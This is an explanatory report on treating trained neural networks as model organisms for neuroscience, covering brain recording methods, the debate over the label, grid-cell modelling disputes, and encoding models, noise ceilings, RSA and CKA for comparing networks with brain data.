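# Artificial neural networks as model organisms for brain science, and neuroscience methods applied to artificial networks

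## Brains, artificial networks and how each is measured

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples to do things like recognising objects in photographs or continuing a piece of text. Their design is loosely based on ideas about the brain. Neuroscientists now use trained networks as stand-ins for brains. They check how well the numbers inside a network predict recordings from a monkey's or a person's brain, and they run experiments on the network that nobody could run on a living animal. Other researchers use neuroscience's methods to find out how the networks themselves work, for instance by studying one artificial neuron at a time or by disabling part of a network to see which ability fails. How far either project can get depends a good deal on what researchers can measure, and they can measure far more in a network than in a brain.

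### Artificial networks

The smallest part of a network is the unit, or artificial neuron. It takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function:

activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is a constant, and the activation is the number that the unit passes on. A common choice of f turns every negative sum into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. With this f, a unit with weights of 0.5 and −3 and b = 0 has an activation of 1 when its inputs are 2 and 0. Inputs of 2 and 1 give a sum of −2, so the activation is 0. A unit does only this, whereas real neurons have rich chemical exchanges and distinct functional parts, as *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out.

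Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input. In a convolutional network, the kind researchers have most often compared with the visual system, a unit in an early layer receives input from only a small patch of the image, and the network applies the same weights at every position. Because activations change with every new input, they are a network's closest counterpart to the firing of neurons. The weights, which stay fixed after training, are analogous to the connections between neurons.

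Nobody sets the weights by hand. Training starts from random values and a loss, L, which measures how wrong the network's answers are on some batch of examples. An algorithm called backpropagation works out, for each weight, how much the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step the other way:

new weight = old weight − η × ∂L/∂w

where η is the size of the step. The program repeats this over many batches until the loss stops falling. So the designers know the training examples, the wiring, the loss and the learning rule, because they chose them, but they do not know what any given unit has come to do. That is the gap that neuroscience's methods might help to fill.

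Language models mostly use a design called the transformer. The program first cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, that is, a long list of numbers. Every layer then updates each token's vector in two parts, attention and feed-forward. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the update as a plain sum, leaving out some smaller components:

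new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention moves information between positions in the text. Each layer has several attention heads. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes each head as selecting which of the current and earlier positions to draw on, gathering information from them and writing it to the current position. To do this, the head computes a "query" vector for the current token and a "key" vector for each token it can read from. The better a key matches the query, the more that token contributes. In "the keys that the man dropped were", a head might draw on the word "keys" when it updates "were", which would help the model get the grammar right. The feed-forward part is a small, ordinary neural network that transforms each token's vector separately, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains.

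Each layer of a transformer adds to a token's vector rather than replacing it, so information can build up from layer to layer. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A unit in a transformer is one coordinate of a layer's output, and its activation is the number at that coordinate for a given token.

### Recording from brains

Neurons signal to one another mainly with spikes, brief electrical pulses. The most direct way to study them is to put a very thin electrode into the tissue beside a cell. From outside the cell, a spike appears as a voltage change of tens to hundreds of microvolts that lasts less than 2 milliseconds, according to *Revealing neuronal function through microelectrode array recordings*. The electrode picks up the neighbours too, so software has to sort the spikes by the cell they came from. (Neurophysiologists call a cell that they have isolated like this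 a "single unit". In what follows, a unit is always artificial and the biological thing is a neuron or a cell.)

Such recordings have become much larger. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, report on 699 probe insertions that 12 laboratories made in 139 mice performing the same decision task. Sorting produced 621,733 separate signals, some of them mixtures of several cells, and 75,708 passed the checks for well-isolated neurons. That is an average of about 108 neurons per probe, and most sessions used two probes at once, so the full set of neurons was never recorded together in one brain.

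Single neurons are also noisy, and their spike counts vary each time an animal sees the same picture. Neuroscientists measure this variation with the Fano factor, the variance of the spike count divided by its mean, and *Age-related changes in behavioural and neural variability in a decision-making task* gives about 1 as a typical value in living animals. A cell that fires 10 spikes on average would then have a variance of 10 and a standard deviation of about 3, so counts of 7 and 13 for the same picture would not be unusual. Averaging over 10 repeats would reduce the standard deviation of the mean to 1. A model that predicts a neuron's response from the picture alone can't predict this variation.

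Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses electrodes that lie on the surface of the cortex, under the skull. Surgeons place them in people only when they need the recordings for treatment, usually before an operation for epilepsy or a tumour, and the patient's condition determines which parts of the cortex the electrodes cover. Each electrode sums the activity of many cells, but the size of the area it records from seems not to be fully settled. *Update on Nonhuman Primate Models of Brain Disease and Related Research Tools* gives ECoG a resolution of 0.1 mm, while *Comparison of tuning properties of gamma and high-gamma power* reports that an electrode 2.3 mm wide draws its signal from about 3 mm of cortex. For electrodes of that size, the larger figure is safer to assume. The signal is much cleaner than in scalp recordings, with amplitudes of up to 50–100 microvolts compared with 10–20.

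Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp. The brain's currents are weak and smeared out after passing through the skull, and Phillips, Vakilna and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Inferring neural sources from electroencephalography* that a typical response at the scalp adds up the activity of millions of synapses, the contacts between neurons. Movement and electrical interference add noise. A deeper problem is that many different patterns of activity inside the head would produce the same readings outside it, so any estimate of a signal's source rests on extra assumptions. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields of the same currents. The skull distorts these fields far less, but they are tiny, around 10⁻¹⁴ tesla for a response to a stimulus according to *ABOT*, and traditional machines need extreme cooling and a shielded room. MEG also largely misses currents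 that point straight out towards the scalp.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen rather than electrical activity. Active tissue uses oxygen, and fresh blood then brings in more than the tissue needs. *Linguistics and human brain* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) puts the peak of this response 6–8 seconds after the neurons were active, by which time a person listening to a story has heard many more words. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, often 3 mm on a side. *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* gives an average of about 40,000 neurons per cubic millimetre of human cortex, so a voxel of that size contains roughly a million neurons.

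In *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI*, Logothetis (2012) argues that it is often wrong to read a bright voxel as a sign that the neurons there are firing more. Simultaneous electrode and fMRI recordings from monkeys' visual cortex suggested that the blood signal follows the input to a region and the processing within it more than the spikes the region sends out. In some cases the blood response stayed at full strength even though spiking had stopped entirely. The signal also may not distinguish excitation from inhibition, and Logothetis thinks better scanners are unlikely to fix this because the problem comes from how the cortex is wired. Predicting fMRI data and predicting spikes are therefore different tests of a network.

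The table sets out what each method can resolve. Zhang and colleagues give the values for every method except single-cell recording.

| Method | Detail in space | Detail in time | Usual subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-cell recording | one neuron | individual spikes | animals, rarely patients |
| ECoG | millimetres | under a millisecond | surgical patients, animals |
| EEG | centimetres | milliseconds | volunteers |
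| MEG | under a centimetre | milliseconds | volunteers |
| fMRI | millimetres | seconds | volunteers |

### Two directions of work

In the first direction, researchers study a trained network in place of a brain. *Deep Neural Networks*, an abstract from Matthias Bethge's laboratory, was an early proposal that networks could join the fly, the rodent and the monkey as "novel model systems" for neuroscience, because researchers can access a network's full wiring diagram and the responses of every neuron. It also suggested using networks to check neuroscience itself, by simulating an experiment on a network under the limits that apply to an animal and seeing whether the conclusions are correct. By then, Daniel Yamins and colleagues (2014) had used linear regression on a network's activations to predict recordings from monkeys' visual cortex, an approach now known as an encoding model. In *Deep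 Neural Networks in Computational Neuroscience*, Kietzmann, McClure and Kriegeskorte name four things that an experimenter can change directly in a network: the statistics of its input, its structure, its objective and its learning algorithm. Richards, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *A deep learning framework for neuroscience*, argue that neuroscientists should describe brains in much the same terms, by their objectives, learning rules and architectures.

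The second direction applies neuroscience methods to artificial networks. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) reviewed these methods in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* and found that machine-learning researchers were already using many of them. Neuroscientists map a cell's receptive field, the kind of stimulus that makes it respond. The equivalent for an artificial unit is to generate an image that maximizes its activation. In convolutional networks, this tends to produce edges in early layers, textures in the middle and whole objects at the end, although many of the middle units are hard to describe in words. The review also covers silencing units, finding a few directions that capture most of the activity of a large population, and comparing two networks by which inputs each represents similarly. It reports a finding by Yixuan Li and colleagues that matters for nearly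 all work on single units. Networks that learned the same task from different random starting weights had units that spanned overlapping subspaces (sets of directions in the space of activations), even where the individual units differed.

Anyone who holds the weights of a network can record every unit at once for any input, read off every connection, and silence or alter any part and then restore it. The people who trained the network can also look up the examples that it learned from, which they do not always publish along with the weights. In a brain, researchers see a small and noisy sample of the activity, know the wiring and the history only in part, and face technical and ethical limits on what they may change. (Chris Olah, who studies the internals of networks, has drawn up a similar list of advantages.)

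Researchers do not always have this access, since outsiders can often reach a company's model only through an interface that hides its internal workings. Barrett and colleagues observe that even with full access, deep networks remained hard to understand, partly because of their size. AlexNet, the image classifier that showed what convolutional networks could do, has 60 million parameters in only 8 layers, and later networks are often much larger. They warn that better recording tools will not be enough for neuroscience without better analysis and theory. They also caution that a method that works on artificial networks may not suit brains, and vice versa. The networks they discuss do not produce spikes, and they learn by backpropagation, which is not biologically plausible in its standard form. Barrett and colleagues considered it an open question whether such networks and brains arrive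 at similar representations or algorithms.

### Two meanings of "alignment"

In AI safety, "alignment" means making AI systems pursue what people intend, but in much of the work that compares networks with brains, it means similarity. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026), for example, defines "brain alignment" as the degree of similarity between a language model's internal representations and human neural activity. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) uses the word in the same way and asks what it takes for a model to count as aligned. A model could be highly aligned in this sense and still do things its makers did not intend.

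From here on, this report uses "alignment" only in the safety sense and uses plainer terms, such as similarity to the brain, for the other sense. The two may be connected. In *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) survey the many fields that study how far the internal representations of two systems agree, and they treat value alignment as a separate topic within the survey. They list as an open problem whether making a system's representations more like ours would also align its behaviour.

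## What it means to use a network as a model organism

Some neuroscientists now go further than Bethge's laboratory did and call a trained network a model organism. Biologists use that term in a fairly specific sense, and a network meets only some of its requirements.

### The biologists' term

The phrase "model organism" became common in the 1990s, when biologists were choosing which genomes to sequence first. In 2000 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) named an official set that included the mouse, the rat, the zebrafish, the fruit fly, a roundworm and budding yeast. Definitions still vary, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) explains, but an influential one comes from the philosophers Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli. In the simplest case, species A is a model for species B if A has a property that represents a feature of B. The features A represents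 are its representational target, and the range of species to which the results extend is its representational scope. Ankeny and Leonelli reserve the term for organisms that have a broad scope and many targets, as well as standard strains, shared databases and a community of researchers to maintain them.

An animal can be useful in a laboratory without being a model of anything. Laboratories once used the frog *Xenopus* for pregnancy tests because it reacts to human hormones, but the frog served as a measuring instrument, not a model of human reproduction. A model organism also has to be partly unknown, because researchers would learn nothing new from experiments on a fly they already understood completely.

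A model organism is a system that researchers study by experiment and did not build to express a theory. They must also have some reason to extend their results to other systems, which is the hardest condition for networks to meet.

### Theories, digital twins and pretrained networks

Most computational models in psychology and neuroscience begin with a hypothesis. A psychologist might suppose that people make decisions by adding up noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold, write this down as an equation with a few parameters, and compare the reaction times it predicts with real ones. The psychologist chose every part of the model. If the predictions are wrong, some part of the hypothesis is wrong.

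A digital twin is a network that researchers fit to recordings from one brain so that they can test it on thousands of pictures they would never have time to show the animal. It resembles the brain because researchers fit it to that brain's responses. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists are divided over whether large models of this sort, which predict brain responses, will help them understand how brains work.

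Engineers train a network to do something useful, such as predicting the next word, and its way of doing so emerges during training. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, argues that this makes a pretrained network more like a mouse or a fruit fly than a classical computational model. Neuroscientists did not design its mechanisms and often don't know what they are, so they must first discover what it computes and then work out how that relates to the brain. Toneva argues against treating a network with a high prediction score as a finished model of the brain. Her group found that a text-only language model could predict activity in the auditory cortex only because it encoded word length. If researchers treat the network as an organism, it makes sense to examine its parts and intervene on them before trusting such a match. They can also alter the network,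 as Toneva does with brain-tuning (further training on brain recordings).

This is good advice about method, but it covers only part of what makes a mouse useful. There is also a reason to expect that what happens in a mouse will happen in a person, and a network's opacity doesn't provide a similar reason. A stock market is also a complicated system that nobody designed to test a theory of the brain, and no neuroscientist would call it a model organism.

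Evelina Fedorenko, who studies the brain's language system at MIT, calls language models such as GPT-2 a "candidate model organism" for language, something the field had lacked, in her contribution to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), by Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues. Studies of patients and brain scans have identified a network of left temporal and frontal areas that supports language and is separate from the systems for knowledge and reasoning. Finding out how these areas work is much harder, because the best tools for analyzing brain circuits are for use on animals, and no animal has language. (Songbirds are good models of vocal learning because they learn their songs by imitation, but a song lacks the grammar and meaning of a sentence.) Language models perform at human level on many language tasks, and Fedorenko's group found that their internal representations are similar to those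 in the human brain during language processing.

She proposes using models in two ways that would be impossible with people. Researchers could train models on more childlike input and compare the development of the models' representations with brain responses in children. They could also lesion particular circuits in a model and compare the damaged model with patients who have aphasia, the loss of language after brain injury.

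A field's only candidate for a model organism can still be a bad one. But Fedorenko's argument changes what the network should be compared with. In vision research, the alternative is the macaque, whose visual cortex is a lot like ours. In the study of grammar, the alternatives are blurry scans and recordings from electrodes that surgeons placed for other reasons, so even a rather poor model organism could be useful if it suggested what to look for in patients.

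### From the network to the brain

Suppose that researchers disable a small group of units in a language model, and the model starts to make grammatical mistakes while still choosing sensible words. They would like to learn something about aphasia from this. Their reasoning would go as follows:

1. The network performs the task that the brain performs.
2. The network's internals resemble the brain's in the respect under study.
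3. So an effect found in the network holds in the brain.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion is only probable, because two systems can be alike in the way researchers checked and differ in another way that matters. In practice, the conclusion is a prediction to test on patients. Researchers can check the first premise by measuring performance, although tasks described as the same can differ somewhat. For example, predicting the next word of a web page is not quite what a person does in a conversation.

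Good performance alone does not show that a network resembles the nervous system it models. Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *The digital sphinx* by connecting the wiring diagram of a roundworm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body. Sensory information from the body went into the worm's neurons, and an artificial network learned by trial and error to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one. This revealed nothing about flies or worms, because worms have no legs and the trained network could compensate for any unsuitable output from the worm's neurons.

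It is a logical mistake to infer that a network works like a brain because it does what a brain does. A network that worked like a brain would do what the brain does, but so might one that works differently. In *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, Guest and Martin (2025) use formal logic to study the use of artificial networks as scientific instruments, and conclude that their field often fails to follow important arguments through to their conclusions.

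Biologists have reason to expect one animal to resemble another before they measure anything. *On model organisms*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that research on mice can tell us about people because both evolved from a common ancestor and develop along similar pathways. The philosophers Arnon Levy and Adrian Currie argue that a model organism is a specimen, a sample from a larger group, so inferences from it depend on background knowledge about relatedness and shared mechanisms. By that standard, a network barely qualifies as a model organism. Networks also lack the brain's diversity of cell types, a difference that Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) stresses. AI safety researchers have borrowed the phrase too, and call models that they deliberately train to misbehave "model organisms of misalignment".

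Common ancestry is a reason to presume that two species share a mechanism, though later findings can overturn that presumption. Chimpanzees, for example, are among our closest relatives, but HIV does not make them ill in the way it does people. Artificial networks and brains have no common ancestry to support such a presumption, so researchers have to show the resemblance separately for each feature they want to study.

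### Whether hard tasks have few solutions

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins argue in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* that systems with different origins should arrive at similar solutions to difficult computations, much as birds and bats evolved wings independently. An easy task, like telling bright pictures from dark ones, has many solutions, so two systems that can do it may have nothing else in common. Recognising a chair from any angle, in any light and in a cluttered room is far harder, and there may be only a few ways to do it. If so, a network and a brain that can both do it are likely to do it in similar ways. Cao and Yamins call this the contravariance principle, because the variety of solutions decreases as difficulty increases.

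Part of the argument is just set theory. Let S(T) be the set of all systems that can perform task T. A system that performs both T₁ and T₂ has to be in both sets:

S(T₁ and T₂) = S(T₁) ∩ S(T₂)

The set of systems that meet two requirements can't be larger than the set that meets either one alone, so adding requirements never adds solutions. But the set could shrink from a million systems to two, and those two could still be completely different. Whether the remaining systems are alike is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on what else they share, such as limits on the number of cells or a layered structure.

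There is some evidence of convergence among networks. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024, which holds that networks trained on large and varied data tend to converge on the same representations. They speculated that the brain's visual representations do too. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, treats convergence as the default and looks for where it fails, but notes that much later work disputes that the hypothesis always holds. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, offer a reason why networks and brains might be grouped together despite having no common ancestor. Evolution is a blind fitting process, and they ask whether brains also learn by brute-force fitting, as a network does when it optimises millions of weights over millions of observations.

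Animals offer another way to test the idea that systems facing the same task converge on similar solutions. The Transmitter's *Systems and circuit neuroscience need an evolutionary perspective* describes crows, which show high-level cognition with a fairly compact brain, and octopuses, which manage complex behaviour with a partly decentralised nervous system that can control movement locally. Evolution has therefore produced intelligent animals with differently organised nervous systems. A defender of convergence could fairly answer that an octopus with eight boneless arms faces a different task from a monkey with two hands, but by the same reasoning a language model faces a different task from a child.

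We should also expect less convergence at finer levels of detail. Yixuan Li's group found that even two networks of the same design may share subspaces without their individual units matching, so a network's units are unlikely to match a brain's neurons one by one. Claims about how a population of neurons represents faces or words are therefore safer to carry over than claims about what a single unit does.

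### Asking why a brain feature exists

In *Using artificial neural networks to ask 'why' questions of minds and brains* (2023), Nancy Kanwisher, Meenakshi Khosla and Katharina Dobs use networks somewhat differently, to study why brains have the features they have. They train networks on different tasks and see which training produces a given feature. If the feature appears after training on one task but not another, brains may have it because they, too, are optimised for the first task.

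People are worse at recognising most things upside down, but the drop is unusually large for faces, and psychologists have long treated this as a sign that face recognition is special. Dobs and colleagues trained convolutional networks to tell individual faces apart, and these networks showed the same large drop. Networks trained to recognise objects did not, even when their training included just as many faces, which they had to detect but not tell apart. A network trained to tell car models apart did worse on upside-down cars, and one trained on upside-down faces did better with those than with upright ones. It seems that the effect comes from learning to make fine distinctions among things nearly always seen the same way up, and that people show it with faces because those are what they practise on.

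No one could run this experiment on children. It also requires less resemblance between network and brain than the aphasia example does, because the two need only respond to the same training pressure in the same way, even if their circuits differ. The experiment shows that optimisation for face recognition is sufficient to produce the inversion effect, but the brain might still have acquired the effect for some other reason.

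Anatomical constraints can also push a network toward brain-like responses. Jack Lindsey and colleagues, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, trained convolutional networks on image recognition and passed the signal through a narrow layer that mimicked the optic nerve. Units before this bottleneck came to respond to spots of light with a contrasting surround, like cells in the retina, and later units responded to edges at particular angles, like cells in the visual cortex. The results also suggested an answer to an old disagreement about whether the retina picks out useful features or just compresses the picture. The simulated retina did more feature extraction when the simulated cortex was simple and more compression when it was complex, so the retina might do different jobs in mice and monkeys.

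### Grid cells

This way of arguing has met the most resistance in the case of grid cells, which are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus. Each grid cell fires when an animal is at any of many places that form a regular triangular lattice across the floor of a room. Many neuroscientists think that grid cells help with path integration, which means tracking your position from your own speed and direction. In 2018 two groups, one of them at DeepMind, trained recurrent networks (networks that feed their own activations back in at each time step) on path integration and reported units with grid-like activity. These results seemed to show that brains have grid cells because path integration requires them.

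Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete disagreed in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained more than 11,000 networks with different designs, according to Trafton's *Study Urges Caution When Comparing Neural Networks To the Brain*. Nearly 90% learned to path-integrate, but only about a tenth of those had grid-like activity, even though a network needed only one grid-like unit to count.

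Whether the networks formed grids depended mostly on the output they were trained to produce. Networks trained to report their position as coordinates learned the task without forming grids. Grids appeared in networks trained to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, which are neurons that fire when an animal is in one part of a room. Even then, each simulated cell needed a central peak of activity surrounded by a ring of suppressed activity, and all the cells needed the same well-chosen width. Grids did not form when the ring was missing. They also did not form when the cells had mixed widths or several firing locations each, although real place cells are more like that. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that earlier researchers had, in effect, built the grids into their networks.

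Ben Sorscher and colleagues, including Yamins, replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022) that these results were unsurprising. Several of them had already published a mathematical theory of when grids should form. A place cell with a suppressed ring varies across space mostly at about one wavelength, so a network that has to reproduce many such cells does best with waves of that length. If activations also can't go below zero, the best combination is three waves at 60 degrees to one another, which add up to a triangular lattice. The theory predicts grids only under these conditions, and Sorscher and colleagues found that the 11,000 networks matched this prediction. They attribute the low success rate to the settings that Schaeffer and colleagues chose to try. A search that included more settings outside the conditions would have found an even lower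 rate.

They are right that the percentage means little by itself, but the reply gives up the simple version of the claim, because thousands of networks learned path integration well without grids. The remaining explanation is that grids are a good way to produce place cells of a certain shape when activations can't be negative. That could be true of the brain, but somebody would have to show that the brain has such a target, and the evidence on real place cells does not favour it. The same check is worth making for the face results, by testing how many reasonable changes researchers can make to the network's design before the inversion effect disappears.

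### The argument over the name

The psychologist Marc Coutanche wants neuroscientists to stop calling networks model organisms. In The Transmitter's *Reserve the term ‘model organism’ for biological systems* (2026), he accepts that networks are powerful tools for studying vision and language, but objects that researchers have gone from describing them as computational models to putting them on a level with mice, fruit flies and monkeys. He quotes a 2024 paper in Nature Communications that calls deep networks "different model organisms" with visual abilities relevant to ours. He thinks this language could distort funding priorities and that it disregards how much a shared evolutionary history explains.

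An internal NIH study, which the agency discussed in 2016, found that projects using model organisms won grants at a higher rate than NIH applications in general. Ankeny and Leonelli observed that competition for grants was already pushing biologists either to work on the favoured species or to argue that their own species was a model organism in some sense. The label therefore seems to help biologists win grants, but we would need similar figures for neuroscience grants to know whether networks are drawing money away from animals.

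Coutanche has the stronger case on ancestry. Convergence might one day substitute for it, but so far researchers have to establish convergence feature by feature, and the grid cells show how easily they can mistake the effects of their own choices for it. The philosopher Mel Hardalupas has suggested a more modest label, the Krogh organism, after the physiologist August Krogh, who held that many problems are most convenient to study in a particular animal. Physiologists used the squid to study how nerves carry signals because one of its nerve fibres is thick enough to work on easily with electrodes. They did not need the squid to be like a person in other ways. A network is convenient in much the same way, since researchers can access every unit and weight, but a researcher who chose it for that reason would still have to check whether the result holds in the brain.

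## Predicting brain recordings from network activations

To measure how much a trained network's internals have in common with a brain's, most researchers build an encoding model, a fitted formula that predicts recorded brain responses from the network's activations. If the formula also works for pictures or sentences not used to fit it, the activations contain something that the brain's responses depend on, or at least something correlated with it.

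### How an encoding model works

Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, built a fairly typical encoding model. Five people read 1,000 six-word sentences while an fMRI scanner recorded their brain activity. The researchers averaged the signal over each person's language network and then over the five people to get one number per sentence. They ran the same sentences through GPT2-XL, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, and saved one layer's activations at the last token of each sentence. The layer has 1,600 units, so each sentence had 1,600 numbers from GPT2-XL and one from the brain.

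The encoding model predicts the brain's number as a weighted sum of the network's numbers:

ŷᵢ = w₁xᵢ₁ + w₂xᵢ₂ + … + wₙxᵢₙ + b

Here xᵢⱼ is the activation of unit j for sentence i, and ŷᵢ is the predicted response. The w's and b are the same for every sentence. Ridge regression chooses them so as to make this quantity as small as possible:

Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

The first part is the total squared error, with yᵢ as the measured response. The second part penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. Because there are more weights than sentences, without the penalty infinitely many sets of weights could reproduce the 1,000 responses exactly, including their noise, and most would do badly on a new sentence. If researchers first subtract the mean from each unit's activations and from the responses, the best weights are w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X is the table of activations, with one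 row per sentence, and I is the identity matrix.

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, fitted their regressions on 80% of the stimuli and tested them by predicting the responses to the other 20%. They did this five times, leaving out a different fifth each time. The score is usually the Pearson correlation, r, between predicted and measured responses. It is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

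Prediction scores depend on which stimuli researchers hold out for testing. If the sentences come from longer passages, a random split puts sentences from the same passage in both the training and test sets, which makes prediction easier. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, found that holding out whole topics halved the raw scores of trained language models.

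Researchers fit only the regression weights and leave the network's weights fixed. They mostly keep the map linear because a flexible enough map could predict the brain's response from almost any description of the stimulus, even raw pixels. A high score would then be due to the map rather than the network.

Researchers also have to pick which layer's activations to use. Tuckute and colleagues tried all 49 layers of GPT2-XL and kept layer 22, which gave the best predictions for held-out sentences. In vision, the best layer depends on the brain area. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* reports the usual pattern, in which earlier layers better predict V4, a middle stage of the visual system, while later layers better predict the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the highest stage of the pathway for recognising objects.

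### The noise ceiling

The encoding model of Tuckute and colleagues reached a correlation of 0.38 on held-out sentences. This is better than it sounds, because the recordings contain noise that no model can predict. The score that a perfect model would get is called the noise ceiling.

Suppose that each measured response is a signal, s, which depends on the stimulus, plus independent noise, n. The reliability of the recording is the signal's share of the variance:

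reliability = Var(s) / (Var(s) + Var(n))

Researchers can estimate it by presenting the same stimuli twice and correlating the two sets of responses. A perfect model would predict s exactly, and its correlation with the measured response would be

Var(s) / √(Var(s) × (Var(s) + Var(n))) = √reliability

With a reliability of 0.5, the highest possible correlation is √0.5, or about 0.71. A model with a correlation of 0.5 has reached 0.5/0.71, or about 70% of the ceiling. Many papers instead report variance explained, the square of the correlation. On that scale, the same model explains 0.25 out of a possible 0.5, or 50% of the ceiling. Tuckute and colleagues estimated their ceiling at 0.56, which puts their model at about 68% of the ceiling in correlation and 46% in variance explained.

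Repeating stimuli takes up recording time, so researchers usually do it only for the test set. In *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, mice saw up to 52,868 pictures, of which 500 appeared ten times. The researchers recorded 29,608 neurons but analysed only the 14,504 that responded reliably to the repeated pictures. This selection is common and sensible, but it means the scores describe only the more reliable half of the neurons.

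People in language experiments often hear or read each sentence only once, so Schrimpf and colleagues estimated the ceiling by predicting one person's responses from everyone else's and extrapolating to an infinitely large group. The result is how well the best possible model of an average person should do. A model could exceed this ceiling, because a regression fitted to one person could pick up features of that person's responses that the others don't share.

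### Comparing patterns of similarity

Two other popular measures involve no fitting. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008, researchers ask which stimuli each system treats as alike. For every pair of stimuli, i and j, they compute a dissimilarity, often

Dᵢⱼ = 1 − r(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where xᵢ is the full list of activations for stimulus i. They do the same with the brain recordings and then correlate the two sets of dissimilarities, usually by rank:

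RSA score = rank correlation of Dᵢⱼ(network) and Dᵢⱼ(brain) over all pairs i < j

A hundred pictures give 4,950 pairs. If, in both the network and the brain, pictures of cats and dogs produce similar patterns and pictures of trucks produce quite different ones, the score will be high, even if no unit behaves like any particular neuron.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019, works with similarities rather than dissimilarities. After subtracting each unit's mean activation, researchers compute the dot product Kᵢⱼ = xᵢ · xⱼ for every pair of stimuli in the network, and Lᵢⱼ in the same way for the brain. In its linear form,

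CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

It runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means that the two tables of similarities are the same up to an overall scale.

Neither measure depends on which unit or neuron carries a given piece of information, so shuffling the units doesn't change the score. RSA with the correlation formula above is also unaffected by the overall strength of each pattern. If one picture produced exactly twice the activation of another in every unit, their dissimilarity would be zero. Ranking the dissimilarities also discards their sizes and keeps only their order. CKA keeps the sizes but is unaffected by rotating the activation space. It depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most, so a subtle distinction that is very important to the brain may hardly affect the score.

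With an encoding model, a network could predict brain recordings perfectly even if much of it had no counterpart in the brain, because the regression can give large weights to useful units and weights near zero to the rest. RSA and CKA count every unit, so such a network would score lower on them. AlKhamissi and colleagues found a serious problem with CKA on current language datasets. It gave a language model similar scores for the sentences people had read and for random strings of tokens, and it even gave untrained models higher scores than trained ones. RSA did separate real sentences from random strings, though less clearly than linear regression did.

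### Monkey vision and Brain-Score

Work from James DiCarlo's laboratory at MIT made encoding models with deep networks popular. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 in two macaques. The monkeys looked at 5,760 pictures of 3D objects from eight categories, including chairs, faces and boats. The objects varied in position, size and angle and stood against unrelated backgrounds, which made them hard for the computer vision systems of the time to recognize. Each picture appeared for 100 milliseconds, and the researchers averaged the spike counts from 70 to 170 milliseconds after it came on.

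They then tested almost 6,000 small convolutional networks on the same pictures, measuring how well each supported object categorisation and how well it predicted IT. Networks that were better for categorisation tended to predict IT better, with a correlation of 0.55 among 2,016 networks with randomly chosen designs and 0.78 among 2,043 networks optimised for categorisation. Although this optimisation used no brain data, the best of the resulting networks predicted IT as well as the best from a third group, which the researchers had selected specifically for predicting IT.

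So Yamins and colleagues built a larger network and optimised it for recognition on a different set of objects. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance at the typical IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below it explained 51.7% in V4, against 34.1% for the best competitor. Because any system that can tell object categories apart might do well, they also tested a hypothetical observer with perfect access to the category labels. It predicted IT much less well than the network did and explained almost none of the variance in V4.

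By their measure, the network left half of the explainable variance in IT unexplained. They also applied RSA and found that the similarities between pictures in the predicted IT responses matched those in the real responses almost up to the noise ceiling. They suggested that much of the unexplained variance might not matter for recognising objects. That may be right, but they computed these similarities from the regression's predictions, not from the raw activations. The regression had already weighted the network's units to fit the monkeys' neurons, so this was an easier test than it looks.

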